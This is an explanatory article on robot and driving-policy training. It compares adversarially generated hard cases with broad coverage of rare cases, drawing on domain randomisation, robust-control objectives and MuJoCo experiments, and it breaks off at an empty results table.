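# Whether adversarially found hard cases improve robot and driving policies more than broad coverage of rare cases

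## The question and the two ways of choosing training cases

A robot or self-driving car acts through a policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers train policies largely in simulation or on recorded data, so they have to decide which situations to include and how often. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for situations in which the current policy fails, and the policy trains on those. The alternative is to train on a wide range of rare situations, regardless of how well the policy handles each one. Researchers disagree about which method produces better policies, and few have compared them directly.

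The question came up in a short exchange on Interconnects, the newsletter of Nathan Lambert, who works on reinforcement learning. In *Using RL's exploitation to debug*, Lambert had argued that robotics and driving companies were missing an obvious use of the detailed simulators in which they already ran their control software. He wanted them to add a second learning program that would set up the simulated world and receive the negative of the robot's reward. In the post's example, a robot moves objects from a pile onto a conveyor belt, and the second program chooses the objects and the belt's speed. It might produce objects that slip out of a weak grip, or that seem to land on the belt and then fall off. It might also produce shapes the robot could not pick up at all, which Lambert thought not that interesting. He called the idea adversarial verification and meant it to show engineers where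 an existing controller fails. The post barely touched on whether training on those failures would improve a policy.

A reader who commented on Interconnects (2022) on 27 October had co-written *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021). In that study, training on adversarially generated objects beat domain randomisation on a real grasping robot. The reader still wondered "whether adversarial cases are truly useful for training better robotic policies", and suggested that in settings like driving, covering the rare cases could often help more than finding harder ones. Combining domain randomisation with adversarial training, the reader added, might achieve both. Lambert called this a great answer and replied about generative models, but did not address the doubt.

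### Policies, simulators and two ways to learn

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error. After the policy acts, a formula scores the result with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward it can expect over time. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) define the goal this way in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. The formula can be very simple. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) penalised a simulated car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and relied on imitation for the rest of good driving.

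Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert, usually a human driver, by making the expert's action more probable in each recorded situation. It needs no reward, but it has little to copy where demonstrations are scarce, and small errors carry the car into positions that the expert never visited. If a simulator produces a training case that no human has driven through, such as a particular cut-in, there is no expert action to imitate, but the policy can still be trained with a reward.

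A simulator computes what happens after each action. For robots it is usually a physics engine with adjustable values for mass, friction or motor delay. For cars, the kind that takes the least computing is log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy does. Lu and colleagues used this kind. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, has a far more elaborate simulator that generates camera and lidar data for events as unlikely as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

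All simulators are inaccurate in some respect. For example, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) note in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that simulations often underestimate friction, and the resulting motor commands can then be too weak to get the real robot moving. Domain randomisation became popular as a remedy for this mismatch. Covering rare events is a related but different task, and the 2022 comment used domain randomisation as a stand-in for it.

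### Drawing the world at random

An engineer training a four-legged robot to walk on unfamiliar floors can start by choosing which physical properties to vary in simulation, such as the friction between foot and floor, and setting a range for each. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) varies the friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.1, with lower values meaning a more slippery floor. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws a value from the range. The project ran 4,096 simulated environments in parallel on one graphics card, and every 10 to 15 seconds a random push reset the robot's speed to a value of up to one metre per second in either direction. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average reward over all the runs, then repeats the process with new values. A gait that works only on grippy floors earns less reward on slippery ones, so training moves away from it.

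The random choice of friction does not depend on how well the policy is doing. Slippery floors turn up as often as grippy ones, even if the finished robot will rarely meet one. The same project also made its terrain higher and rougher as training went on, so even this simple example includes a schedule of difficulty. Designers choose the friction range by judging where the robot will go. *CTBC* (2025), on a wheeled two-legged robot that climbs obstacles without vision, uses friction values from 0.2 to 1.6 so that the policy finds traction on many kinds of real surface.

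Muratore and colleagues point out that most methods draw every parameter independently, which is convenient but limits what the draws can represent. Independent draws also make bad combinations rare. If a robot falls only when floor, payload, motor strength and push are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, it falls in one run in 10,000, or about once every two or three batches of 4,096 runs, and a single fall barely changes the average. Widening the ranges also cannot add a hazard that no parameter describes, such as a missing floor tile when the floor varies only in friction.

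### Letting an opponent choose

Adversarial training starts from an ordinary scene, such as a car driving among other vehicles on a multi-lane road. An attacking program picks one of the other vehicles and rewrites its path, for example so that it pulls into the car's lane. The crudest attacker in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) fits a curve that intercepts the car's route, which produces an aggressive cut-in or emergency braking. A more selective attacker, from an earlier framework called CAT, chooses among possible paths by how likely each is to end in a collision with the latest version of the car's driving policy. The policy then drives through the altered scene and loses reward if it crashes, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy. In the next round, the attacker runs against the adjusted policy and searches for a new path,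 since the cut-in that caused the last crash may now be harmless.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) sets this up as a game in which an attacker minimises the reward that the driving policy maximises. According to the paper, if nothing restrains the attacker, the policy no longer gets a useful training signal and collapses into overcautious driving. If a truck swerves across the lane two metres ahead at speed, no steering or braking helps, so the policy can't learn from the crash how to drive better. Muratore and colleagues give the same warning for robots. Without further restrictions, an adversary can always build a task that the policy cannot win, so the designer has to tune the adversary's strength, and results are sensitive to that setting.

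In much of the machine learning literature, "adversarial" refers to attacks on a network's input, such as small changes to the pixels of a camera image. Schott and colleagues separate altered observations from altered dynamics. Altered observations leave the world unchanged and do harm only if they change the policy's decision, whereas altered dynamics change the state of the world and so affect everything later in the run. Adam Gleave, who studied physical attacks, told the podcast AXRP (2020) that anyone with control over a robot's sensors would have much easier ways of breaking it. His adversary was therefore another agent in the same simulated space, with the same set of actions as its victim, and it still caused the victim to fail in surprising ways. The 2022 question concerns adversaries that change the situation (the objects to grasp, the floor, the other drivers).

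### Static, adaptive and adversarial randomisation

The commenter described domain randomisation and adversarial training as two things one might combine, whereas Muratore and colleagues count adversarial training as a branch of domain randomisation. In their static class, the randomisation ranges stay fixed throughout training, as the friction range did for the four-legged robot. Static methods need no data from the real robot and give quick results, but the final policy usually does worse in the real world than one trained with adaptive methods. Adaptive methods revise the ranges during training, typically by comparing simulated runs with runs on the physical robot, which takes robot time and risks an accident with a half-trained policy.

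In the adversarial class, a disturbance works against the policy. The standard example is a 2017 experiment by Pinto and colleagues, in which one agent learned to control a simulated robot while a second learned to push it at set points on its body. The two agents trained in turns. Muratore and colleagues classify this approach as randomisation because either the adversary's behaviour is highly random or a random process decides when it acts.

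In this scheme, "adaptive" mostly means adjusted to match reality. A method can match its friction range to the laboratory floor without looking for the policy's weak spots. Some methods adjust the ranges according to the policy's performance. For a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, OpenAI widened the range of each parameter until performance dropped by more than a set amount. Muratore and colleagues discuss that work under curriculum learning, the practice of going from easier tasks to harder ones. OpenAI's method falls between coverage that ignores the policy's performance and a search for cases that make the policy fail, which is roughly where the commenter hoped to find a combination.

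### Rare cases and hard cases

The comment contrasted "rare cases" with "harder cases", but much of the driving literature uses the two words almost interchangeably. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), which studies object detection in lidar data, separates them most clearly. A detector fails on a rare object, such as a pedestrian in a Halloween costume, because the training data held few others like it, and more data helps. The paper calls an object hard if it is ambiguous, such as a car so distant or well hidden that only a few laser points reach it, and more examples of that kind do not help. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) adds that a rare case need not be difficult, even if the developers never saw one like it.

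For a whole driving policy, it is more useful to define "hard" more broadly, as a situation in which the current policy, or most policies, often fail for any reason. A situation that is too ambiguous for a detector may still be manageable for the policy, because the car can slow down when, for example, a parked van blocks its view.

| | Easy for most policies | Hard for most policies |
|---|---|---|
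| **Common** | An empty street with nobody else moving | A neighbouring car about to change lanes |
| **Rare** | A pedestrian in a Halloween costume who stays on the pavement | A scooter falling into the car's path |

The table includes the lane change because *Critical Example Mining for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Flow-based Generative Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which prediction errors were relatively high just before a vehicle moved sideways and when it braked suddenly in a line of traffic. Both events are common. An adversary concentrates on the right-hand column and coverage on the bottom row, so both would train on the falling scooter. Coverage also includes many costumed pedestrians whom the car would have passed safely anyway, while the adversary keeps selecting lane changes for as long as the car handles them badly.

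Rarity is hard to measure, which partly explains why it gets confused with difficulty. Lu and colleagues used a model of difficulty as a proxy for rarity, reasoning that a direct measure was hard to construct and that challenging scenes are generally less frequent. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, released 4,021 driving segments of kinds that make up less than 0.03% of Waymo's driving. They checked this figure on 6.4 million miles of logs. Automatic filters kept about 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept 30% of that. But one of their 11 categories consists of scenes hand-picked for being challenging. They also compared datasets using a "rarity score" from a language model that was instructed to consider complexity and risk as well as rarity, so a high score could reflect any of the three. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, complain that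 people talk about the "long-tail challenge" without defining it, but the events in their own definition are safety-critical as well as rare.

### Natural sampling and coverage sampling

A second confusion, between natural sampling and broad coverage, does more damage to the evidence. Natural sampling means training on a driving log as it stands. Papers tend to call such a log "unbiased" data or the "full dataset", which sounds like broad coverage. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, had more than 14,000 hours of logged driving, cut into ten-second segments. In a random sample they inspected, about half the segments showed no other moving road user, and in another quarter the others were not necessarily close enough to affect the car. The log may well contain thousands of rare cases, but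 natural sampling gives them almost no weight. Liu and Feng explain that each training step averages over a batch of examples, so the few informative ones are lost among the ordinary ones.

Coverage sampling deliberately evens out how often each category of case appears in training. With the categories of Xu and colleagues, one could draw cut-ins, debris, cyclists and construction zones equally often, whatever their share of real driving. The result depends on the categories, and any list of them is limited because, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* states, road driving is too open for anyone to anticipate all the rare cases.

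Bronstein and colleagues write that they need a way to give rare segments more weight. To do this, they use a model that predicts whether planning software under development would crash, or nearly crash, in a simulation of the segment. One of their sampling schemes aims for an even spread, but only across these difficulty scores. Their comparison of the selected segments with the full log therefore tests hard cases against natural sampling, which leaves open the commenter's question of how hard cases would do against an even spread of rare ones.

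### What counts as a better policy

A policy can improve on one test and get worse on another. Bronstein and colleagues measured average performance on 20,000 segments drawn evenly from their logs, and used a separate set of 10,000 from the top 1% of difficulty scores. Researchers usually test performance on rare events with a separate set, though this one again uses hard cases as a proxy for rare ones. A test can also include an attacker. *Adv-BMT* (2025) tests policies both on 100 unmodified scenes from Waymo's data and on versions of those scenes with generated collisions added.

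For a fleet operator, the probability of a failure in normal traffic combines ordinary and rare events. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines safety similarly, as the probability that a safety measure falls below a threshold in normal traffic. For illustration, suppose that 300 of a million driving segments are rare cases, and that the policy fails in one in ten of those and one in 100,000 of the rest. It then fails 30 times in rare segments and about 10 times in ordinary ones. Training that halves the rare failures reduces the total from 40 to 25. But if the same training also makes the car overreact, so that ordinary failures triple, the total rises to 45, even though the policy fails half as often on rare cases.

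Performance against an attacker counts toward that sum only to the extent that the attacker's scenes resemble things that happen on the road. It is still worth measuring when nobody knows the true frequencies, because a policy that performs well in the worst case depends less on accurate estimates of those frequencies.

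## What theory predicts

Adversarial training and coverage sampling train the policy to maximise different quantities. Let x be a situation, such as a floor with a certain friction or a stretch of road with certain drivers on it. Let p(x) be the share of training runs in x, and let J(π, x) be the return, meaning the total reward that policy π can expect in x. A policy's return varies across situations, so a training method has to combine these returns into a single number before it can improve the policy.

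### Four objectives

Domain randomisation maximises the average return:

max over π of E[J(π, x)], with x drawn from p

Each situation counts in proportion to its probability p, so a policy can raise its average by failing completely in a rare situation if that slightly improves its performance in a common one. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) warn in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that a policy with a good average may do better on one set of simulator settings at the expense of another.

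An unrestricted adversary leads to the worst-case objective:

max over π of the minimum of J(π, x), with x anywhere in a set U

Control engineers call U, the set of situations the adversary can choose from, the uncertainty set. Only the policy's performance in its worst situation counts, regardless of how often that situation occurs, so the designer's choice of what to include in U matters a great deal. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) say in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* that a large set can produce an over-conservative policy and a small one a risky policy. They add that the problem is NP-hard for an arbitrary set, which means no known fast method works in general. Most researchers get round this by letting the adversary choose the physics separately for every combination of state and action. For a walking robot, that allows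 a floor that turns slippery exactly where each foot lands, which is harsher than any real floor.

Conditional value at risk lies between the average and the worst case. It is the average return over the worst few per cent of situations:

max over π of the average of J(π, x) over the worst share α of x drawn from p

When α is 100%, this objective is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. If α is 5% and the simulator runs 4,096 environments at once, the algorithm learns from the roughly 205 with the lowest returns. Vinitsky and colleagues call this objective a soft version of the worst case and cite EPOpt, an earlier algorithm that applied it to randomised simulators.

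Minimax regret compares the policy with the best that any policy could do. If B(x) is the best achievable return in situation x, the objective is:

min over π of the maximum of B(x) − J(π, x), with x anywhere in U

An unsolvable scenario has no regret, because the best achievable return, B(x), is as low as the policy's own. An adversary that maximizes regret therefore gets no reward for creating an unavoidable crash, such as one where a truck swerves across the lane two metres ahead. But B(x) is usually unknown, so training algorithms have to estimate it.

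An invented example shows how the objectives can conflict. A delivery robot meets dry floors in 90% of runs, wet floors in 8% and ice in 2%. The best achievable returns are 100, 80 and 10, respectively.

| Policy | Dry | Wet | Ice | Average | Worst case | Worst 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 0 | 93.2 | 0 | 32.0 | 40 |
| Steady | 92 | 75 | 2 | 88.8 | 2 | 60.4 | 8 |
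| Crawling | 40 | 40 | 10 | 39.4 | 10 | 34.0 | 60 |

The fast policy has the best average. The crawling policy has the best worst case, but it gives up most of its speed on dry floors for ten points on ice. The steady policy is best by both conditional value at risk and minimax regret. If ice made up at least 10% of runs, the worst 10% could consist entirely of ice, and the crawling policy would become best by conditional value at risk. The steady policy would still be best by minimax regret, because that measure does not depend on how often ice occurs and there is little to gain on ice.

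### Sliding between the worst case and the original mix

One formula connects the average to the worst case. Suppose an adversary may replace p with another distribution q, and tries to make the policy's average return as low as possible, but pays a penalty for departing from p. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. At the adversary's best choice, J(x) + τ·log(q(x)/p(x)) has the same value for every x, and rearranging gives

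q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(−J(x)/τ)

where J(x) is the current policy's return. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* uses this formula to choose the paths of attacking cars, with a model of ordinary traffic as p. The number τ is called the temperature. When it is close to zero, small differences in return produce enormous differences in weight, and nearly all the training goes to the worst situation. When it is large, the exponential is close to 1 everywhere and q returns to p.

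Take three situations that are equally common under p, with returns scaled to 1, 0.5 and 0. The formula divides the training as follows:

| Temperature τ | Return 1 | Return 0.5 | Return 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 18.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| 5 | 30.1% | 33.2% | 36.7% |

These temperatures are meaningful only relative to the scale of the returns. If every return were ten times larger, τ would also have to be ten times larger to give the same split.

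The bottom row comes out nearly even only because p was even, so a high temperature does not by itself give coverage sampling. Suppose that the situation with return 1 makes up 98% of a driving log, the one with return 0.5 makes up 1.9%, and the one with return 0 makes up 0.1%. At τ = 5, the worst situation gets 0.12% of the training, barely more than under natural sampling. At τ = 0.1 it gets 85%, despite being nearly a thousand times rarer than the easy one. A designer who wants coverage has to flatten p first, and can then lower the temperature to shift training towards failures. The driving paper describes a high temperature as a retreat to domain randomisation, but its formula then restores the mix of situations in its traffic model.

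### The curse of rarity

For a fleet operator who cares about total failures, an average that counts each situation as often as it naturally occurs gives every situation the right weight. But an algorithm can hardly learn from the rare situations in that average. Training adjusts the policy along a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the average return fastest, and the algorithm estimates the gradient from a batch of examples.

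Liu and Feng call the resulting problem the curse of rarity and state it as a theorem. They divide the data into ordinary and safety-critical events, and assume that ordinary events contribute nothing to the gradient on average, though each one adds random noise. The gradient can be estimated from the whole batch, or with the contribution of every ordinary example set to zero. Both estimates are correct on average, but the variance of the whole-batch estimate is at least 1/p times as large, where p is the critical events' share of the data. If one example in a million is critical, the whole-batch estimate needs at least a million times as many examples to be equally precise, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

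The factor of 10^r also requires that an example's squared gradient does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. But a new driving policy also learns a lot from ordinary driving, such as how to stay in its lane, so the assumption that ordinary events contribute nothing fits better late in training. The two conditions are therefore unlikely to both hold well at the same time. Liu and Feng consider neither strictly necessary. The problem is real, but the exact factor is best treated as an idealisation.

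In the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and Feng put the rate of fatal crashes for human drivers at about 0.01 per million miles. They put disengagements, in which the automated system hands over control or a safety driver takes it, at about 20 per million miles, based on California's reports for 2021. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a million miles come to 12 million ten-second segments, so about one segment in 600,000 would contain a disengagement. An algorithm that draws 1,000 segments at a time would draw one about every 600 batches. The shortage grows as policies improve, since a policy that fails half as often produces half as many failures to learn from. Liu and Feng add that existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle imbalances below 1,000 to 1, while those in safety-critical perception tasks often exceed a million to 1.

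All this counts against natural sampling, and supports coverage sampling and adversarial training about equally. The theorem doesn't specify how to find the critical events, which could come from a list of rare categories or from an adversary's search. According to the 2022 version, a set made up only of crashes may not work, because the gradient needs both crashes the car should have avoided and near misses it handled well. An adversary strong enough to cause a crash every time leaves out the near misses.

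Both remedies also change the objective. If an event appears in training 1,000 times as often as on the road, each example has to count one-thousandth as much for the policy to maximise its average performance on the road. Without that correction, the policy learns trade-offs, such as braking at every parked van, that would suit a world full of these events.

### A worked example

How much each method helps a fleet depends on how often the situations it targets occur and how much training can reduce failures in them. The following numbers are invented.

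| Kind of drive | Share of drives | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 98% | 0.1% | 98 |
| Rare but solvable | 1.9% | 20% | 380 |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 90% | 90 |

An adversary that looks for the highest failure rate picks the extreme drives, but no policy could avoid failing in 85% of them. Perfect training on these drives would lower their failure rate from 90% to 85%. Because they make up 0.1% of all drives, that would prevent 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 failures per drive, or 5 per 100,000 drives. Suppose that coverage sampling cuts the failure rate in the rare, solvable drives, which make up 1.9% of all drives, from 20% to 5%. That would prevent 0.019 × 0.15 = 0.00285 failures per drive, or 285 per 100,000 drives, which is 57 times as many.

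The result reverses if training can cut the failure rate from 90% to 10% on extreme drives, but only from 2% to 1% on rare ones. Training on adversarial cases then prevents failures in 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.0008 of all drives, about four times the 0.019 × 0.01 = 0.00019 that broad coverage prevents.

In general, the adversary's choice is better when

(share of extreme drives) × (achievable cut in their failure rate) > (share of rare drives) × (achievable cut in theirs)

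Rare drives are 19 times as common as extreme ones in both versions, so training on extreme cases prevents more failures only if it cuts the extreme failure rate by more than 19 times as much as training on rare cases cuts the rare one. The extreme cut was a third as large as the rare cut in the first version and 80 times as large in the second. The failure rate before training guided the adversary, but it affects this condition only by limiting how large the cut can be.

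An adversary that picks the cases with the highest regret would have chosen well in both versions. If the achievable rates above are the best possible, regret in the first version is 5 percentage points for the extreme drives and 15 for the rare ones. In the second version, it is 80 points for the extreme drives and 1 for the rare ones. Regret doesn't account for how often a situation occurs, so this adversary would still choose badly if it found a solvable situation that almost never happens.

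The arithmetic treats the three kinds of drive as separate, but in practice one policy handles all three. Learning to survive extreme cut-ins might teach a car to keep a longer distance, which would also prevent failures in rare drives. To match coverage in the first version, this spillover would have to cut the rare failure rate from 20% to about 5.3%. Spillover can also do harm. A rise in the common failure rate from 0.1% to 0.106% would be enough to cancel the five failures that adversarial training prevents. Severity matters too. If a failure in an extreme drive did more than 57 times as much damage as one in a rare drive, adversarial training would prevent more damage than coverage even in the first version.

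### The case for broad coverage

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the main published guarantee for domain randomisation. It models the simulator as a set of M possible worlds, one of which matches the real world. Each training run uses a world drawn uniformly at random, and its identity is hidden from the policy. The guarantee concerns the trained policy's regret, which is how far its return in the real world falls short of the best possible return there.

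The proof starts from the assumption that some policy has a regret of at most C in every world. Its average regret is then also at most C. The domain-randomised policy has the highest average return of any policy, and therefore the lowest average regret, so its average regret is at most C too. Because regret is never negative, the domain-randomised policy's regret in any single world is at most M × C, even if all of its regret falls in that world.

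What remains is to find a policy with a small C. When the worlds are clearly distinguishable, Chen and colleagues construct one that tries out informative actions until it has worked out which world it is in, and then acts optimally. When they may closely resemble one another, the proof borrows from the theory of exploration and arrives at a gap of order

D·√(M³·H·log(MH))

where H is the number of steps in a run and D limits the expected time needed to get from any state to any other. The gap grows more slowly than H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long runs. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of worlds, no policy can avoid a gap of order √(DMH).

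The same reasoning works when the worlds are not equally likely, but the bound on regret in situation x becomes C/p(x). This may be the best theoretical argument for flattening the distribution. If a situation makes up one in a million training runs, the bound is a million times C. If the designer sorts situations into 100 categories and draws from each category equally often, the bound falls to 100 times C, at least for categories whose members resemble one another. Minimax regret does better still on this measure, because it minimizes C directly.

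Several assumptions limit what this means for robots and cars:

- The real world has to be in the simulator's set.
- Training has to find the best policy for the average, which no practical algorithm can promise.
- The policy needs a memory, so that it can infer the friction of a floor from how its last few steps went.
- It has to be possible to get from every state to every other. A robot that can stand up again after a fall may satisfy this, but a wrecked car does not. Without the assumption, Chen and colleagues show that the gap can grow in proportion to H, which is as bad as possible.
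- If the parameters vary continuously, returns must change smoothly near the real world, and training must have a reasonable chance of drawing a world close to it.

The bound is also very loose. Rewards in the model are at most 1 per step, so no gap can exceed H. With 100 worlds, D set to 1 and constant factors ignored, the bound falls below H only in runs of more than about 20 million steps, which is over three weeks of uninterrupted driving at ten decisions a second.

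Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, attribute part of the steep growth with M to uniform randomisation ignoring data from the real system. They study methods that first fit the distribution of simulator settings to recorded movements. As the data grow, the fitted distribution shrinks to a single point at the true settings, provided that the simulator can reproduce the real system and that no other mix of settings explains the data equally well. This helps with a robot arm that has one unknown friction value, but does little for a car, whose surroundings vary from one drive to the next.

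Theory does not support making the ranges as wide as possible either. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may favour actions that are safe under all of them, and so behave cautiously even on the robot it was designed for. Random draws can therefore also produce the overcautious behaviour that people associate with adversaries. Implausible combinations of settings can teach the policy to ignore differences that matter.

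### The case for hard cases

Broad coverage requires someone to decide which situations to cover. The best argument for training on hard cases is that it can protect against changes nobody listed. In distributionally robust optimisation, the designer sets a distance ρ, and training minimises the average loss under the worst distribution within that distance of the training data. Loss is a penalty and corresponds to negative return. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state that if the data met in operation lie within distance ρ, the average loss on them cannot exceed the worst-case average that training minimised. This guarantee follows almost directly from the definition.

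Duchi and Namkoong also show that, for the family of distances they study, this is equivalent to penalising only the losses above a certain threshold. Conditional value at risk is a limiting case. When it is applied to the worst 1% of drives, it protects every group that makes up at least 1% of all drives, because no such group can have a higher average loss than that worst 1%. The group could be drives with cyclists at dusk, or one that no engineer has thought of.

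This protection requires more data. In Duchi and Namkoong's analysis, the error from having only n examples shrinks like 1/√n when the designer guards against moderate shifts, so halving it takes four times the data. For larger shifts, the error shrinks more slowly. With one setting of their distance measure, it shrinks like n to the power −1/5, so halving it takes 32 times the data. They prove that no method can do much better. They do not guarantee any advantage over ordinary training if the actual shift is not the worst one.

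These distances let the adversary reweight only situations that can already occur under the training distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that have no chance of appearing there. Protecting against an event that occurs in one drive in a million would also require setting α to one in a million. A million recorded drives would then provide only about one to learn from, so the curse of rarity still applies.

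Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a different distance, based on how far one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into another. It allows new situations, as long as they are close to old ones. For each training example z₀, an inner search looks for the altered example z that maximises

loss(z) − γ·cost(z, z₀)

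where the cost measures how far z has moved and γ sets the price of moving it. The model then trains on the altered examples. With high probability, the average loss under any distribution within distance ρ is at most γρ, plus the average of that maximum over the training data, plus an error that shrinks like 1/√n.

The inequality requires only a bounded loss, but computing the bound requires the search to find the true maximum. The search does so reliably only if the loss changes smoothly and γ is large enough to keep the alterations small. Adversarial traffic is a poor fit for these two conditions, because an aggressive cut-in changes a scene substantially and the loss jumps when two cars touch. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes a heuristic like the others when alterations are large, and that the bound may be too loose for security-critical use.

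For policies trained against a learned opponent, the corresponding guarantee comes from game theory. At an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the policy's return under any disturbance the adversary could have used is at least as high as its return against the adversary. The driving paper derives a related bound for real traffic, with a penalty that grows as the attacker departs from normal driving. In practice, training may never reach the equilibrium. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there and may become unstable once the wind stops. The equilibrium may require an adversary that picks north or south at random and keeps to it for a whole run, and a single adversary programmed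 in the usual way cannot represent that strategy.

### Average against worst case in linear systems

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches directly in a setting simple enough for exact analysis. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus random noise, and the cost grows with the square of the state and of the input. An engineer runs N experiments, estimates the system's parameters and draws a confidence region around the estimate. Domain randomisation then picks the controller with the lowest average cost over the region. Robust control picks the controller with the smallest worst-case regret over the region. Fujinami and colleagues call this nonstandard, since robust control normally minimises the worst-case cost. Their baseline, certainty equivalence,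 treats the estimate as exact.

With many experiments, optimising for the average, as domain randomisation does, has a better guarantee than robust control. The excess cost falls in proportion to 1/N under all three methods, where N is the number of experiments, but domain randomisation matches the best rate any method can achieve, up to a constant factor. The bound for robust control can be larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown parameters. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that this gap is real and arises because robust control is conservative, but they have not proved it.

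Planning for the worst case helps when data comes from only a few experiments. In one example, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 at every step unless the controller counteracts it. An engineer who estimates the factor at 1.01 and trusts that estimate chooses a correction that lowers the true factor only to about 1.008, so the state still grows without limit. A controller designed for the largest value in a range that includes the true value keeps the factor below 0.97, and the system settles.

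Simulations of a system with three state variables, repeated with 500 random seeds, agreed with the analysis. Domain randomisation and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, and with more experiments domain randomisation outperformed robust control. Fujinami and colleagues could not prove that domain randomisation would succeed with few experiments, because they could not rule out that a controller with good average performance across the region would do very badly near the true system.

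For robots, the result suggests that worst-case training is most useful when engineers know little about the system and failure is much worse than lost performance. Domain randomisation is easier to compute, since robust control requires difficult optimisation even for linear systems. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) credits much of domain randomisation's practical success to its simplicity and its efficient use of graphics cards. The comparison assumes that the true system is linear and very probably lies inside the confidence region. Fujinami and colleagues think that domain randomisation works in robotics largely because it tolerates simulator errors that no parameter captures, but they leave that case unresolved.

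## Experiments in simulated control tasks

Legged robots are far from linear, so comparing average-case and worst-case training on them requires experiments. Most of these experiments use the same few bodies, simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. Hopper is a single hopping leg, Half-Cheetah is a two-dimensional runner with two legs, Walker2d is a two-dimensional biped, and Ant is a four-legged walker. Each earns reward mainly by moving forward.

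### An opponent that pushes

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the robot's feet meet drag that the simulator left out. A policy that withstands harmful pushes should therefore also cope with wrong values for friction or mass. There are too many possible pushes to try them all, so Pinto and colleagues trained a second agent, the adversary, to find the ones that harm the main policy, which they called the protagonist. Their method is usually known as RARL.

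The robot's policy and the adversary see the same state and both act at every time step. They train in turns, each for several rounds while the other stays fixed. The designer chooses where the adversary can push: the foot on Hopper, both feet on Walker2d, all four feet on Ant, and the torso and both feet on Half-Cheetah. The Hopper adversary learned to push horizontally against the motion while the foot was in the air, and to counteract gravity once it landed, which reduced the foot's grip.

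Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. Even with no disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,854 on Walker2d, against 5,418 for ordinary training, though adversarial training scored slightly lower on Hopper. They then tested the policies with changes to mass, friction, or both. Half-Cheetah's torso, for example, had a mass of 6.36 in training and from 3 to 8 in the test. The adversarially trained policies did better in most combinations.

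The baseline was trained at one mass and one friction value, so the experiment compares adversarial training with training on no variation at all. Pinto and colleagues did not test the alternative of varying the parameters, which they dismissed on the grounds that nobody can list everything that might differ between simulation and reality.

### One adversary or several

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the previously missing comparison between adversarial training and broad coverage of rare cases on the simulated tasks Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant. Their adversary alters the policy's motor commands by up to a quarter of the policy's maximum command.

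The first experiment tested whether training against a single adversary produces a policy that is safe against adversaries in general. Policies from several training runs each faced the adversaries from all the other runs. Each policy scored well against its own adversary and very badly against the others. All the adversaries worked under the same limits, so a policy trained successfully for the worst case would have withstood every one of them. Instead, each policy had adapted to the one adversary it had trained against.

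To keep a policy from adapting too closely to one adversary, Vinitsky and colleagues trained it against a population of adversaries with different random starting weights. Each episode uses one adversary chosen at random, and the other adversaries don't learn from that episode. If the policy adapts too closely to one adversary, another can gain by pushing the other way. Policies trained against three adversaries still performed well when the researchers swapped in adversaries from other training runs.

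Domain randomisation drew mass and friction from the same ranges as the main test. A second test set the friction of individual body parts and the floor to either the highest or the lowest value in the range, in eight combinations that no method had trained on. The table shows average scores over ten training runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | Randomisation | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
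|---|---|---|---|---|---|
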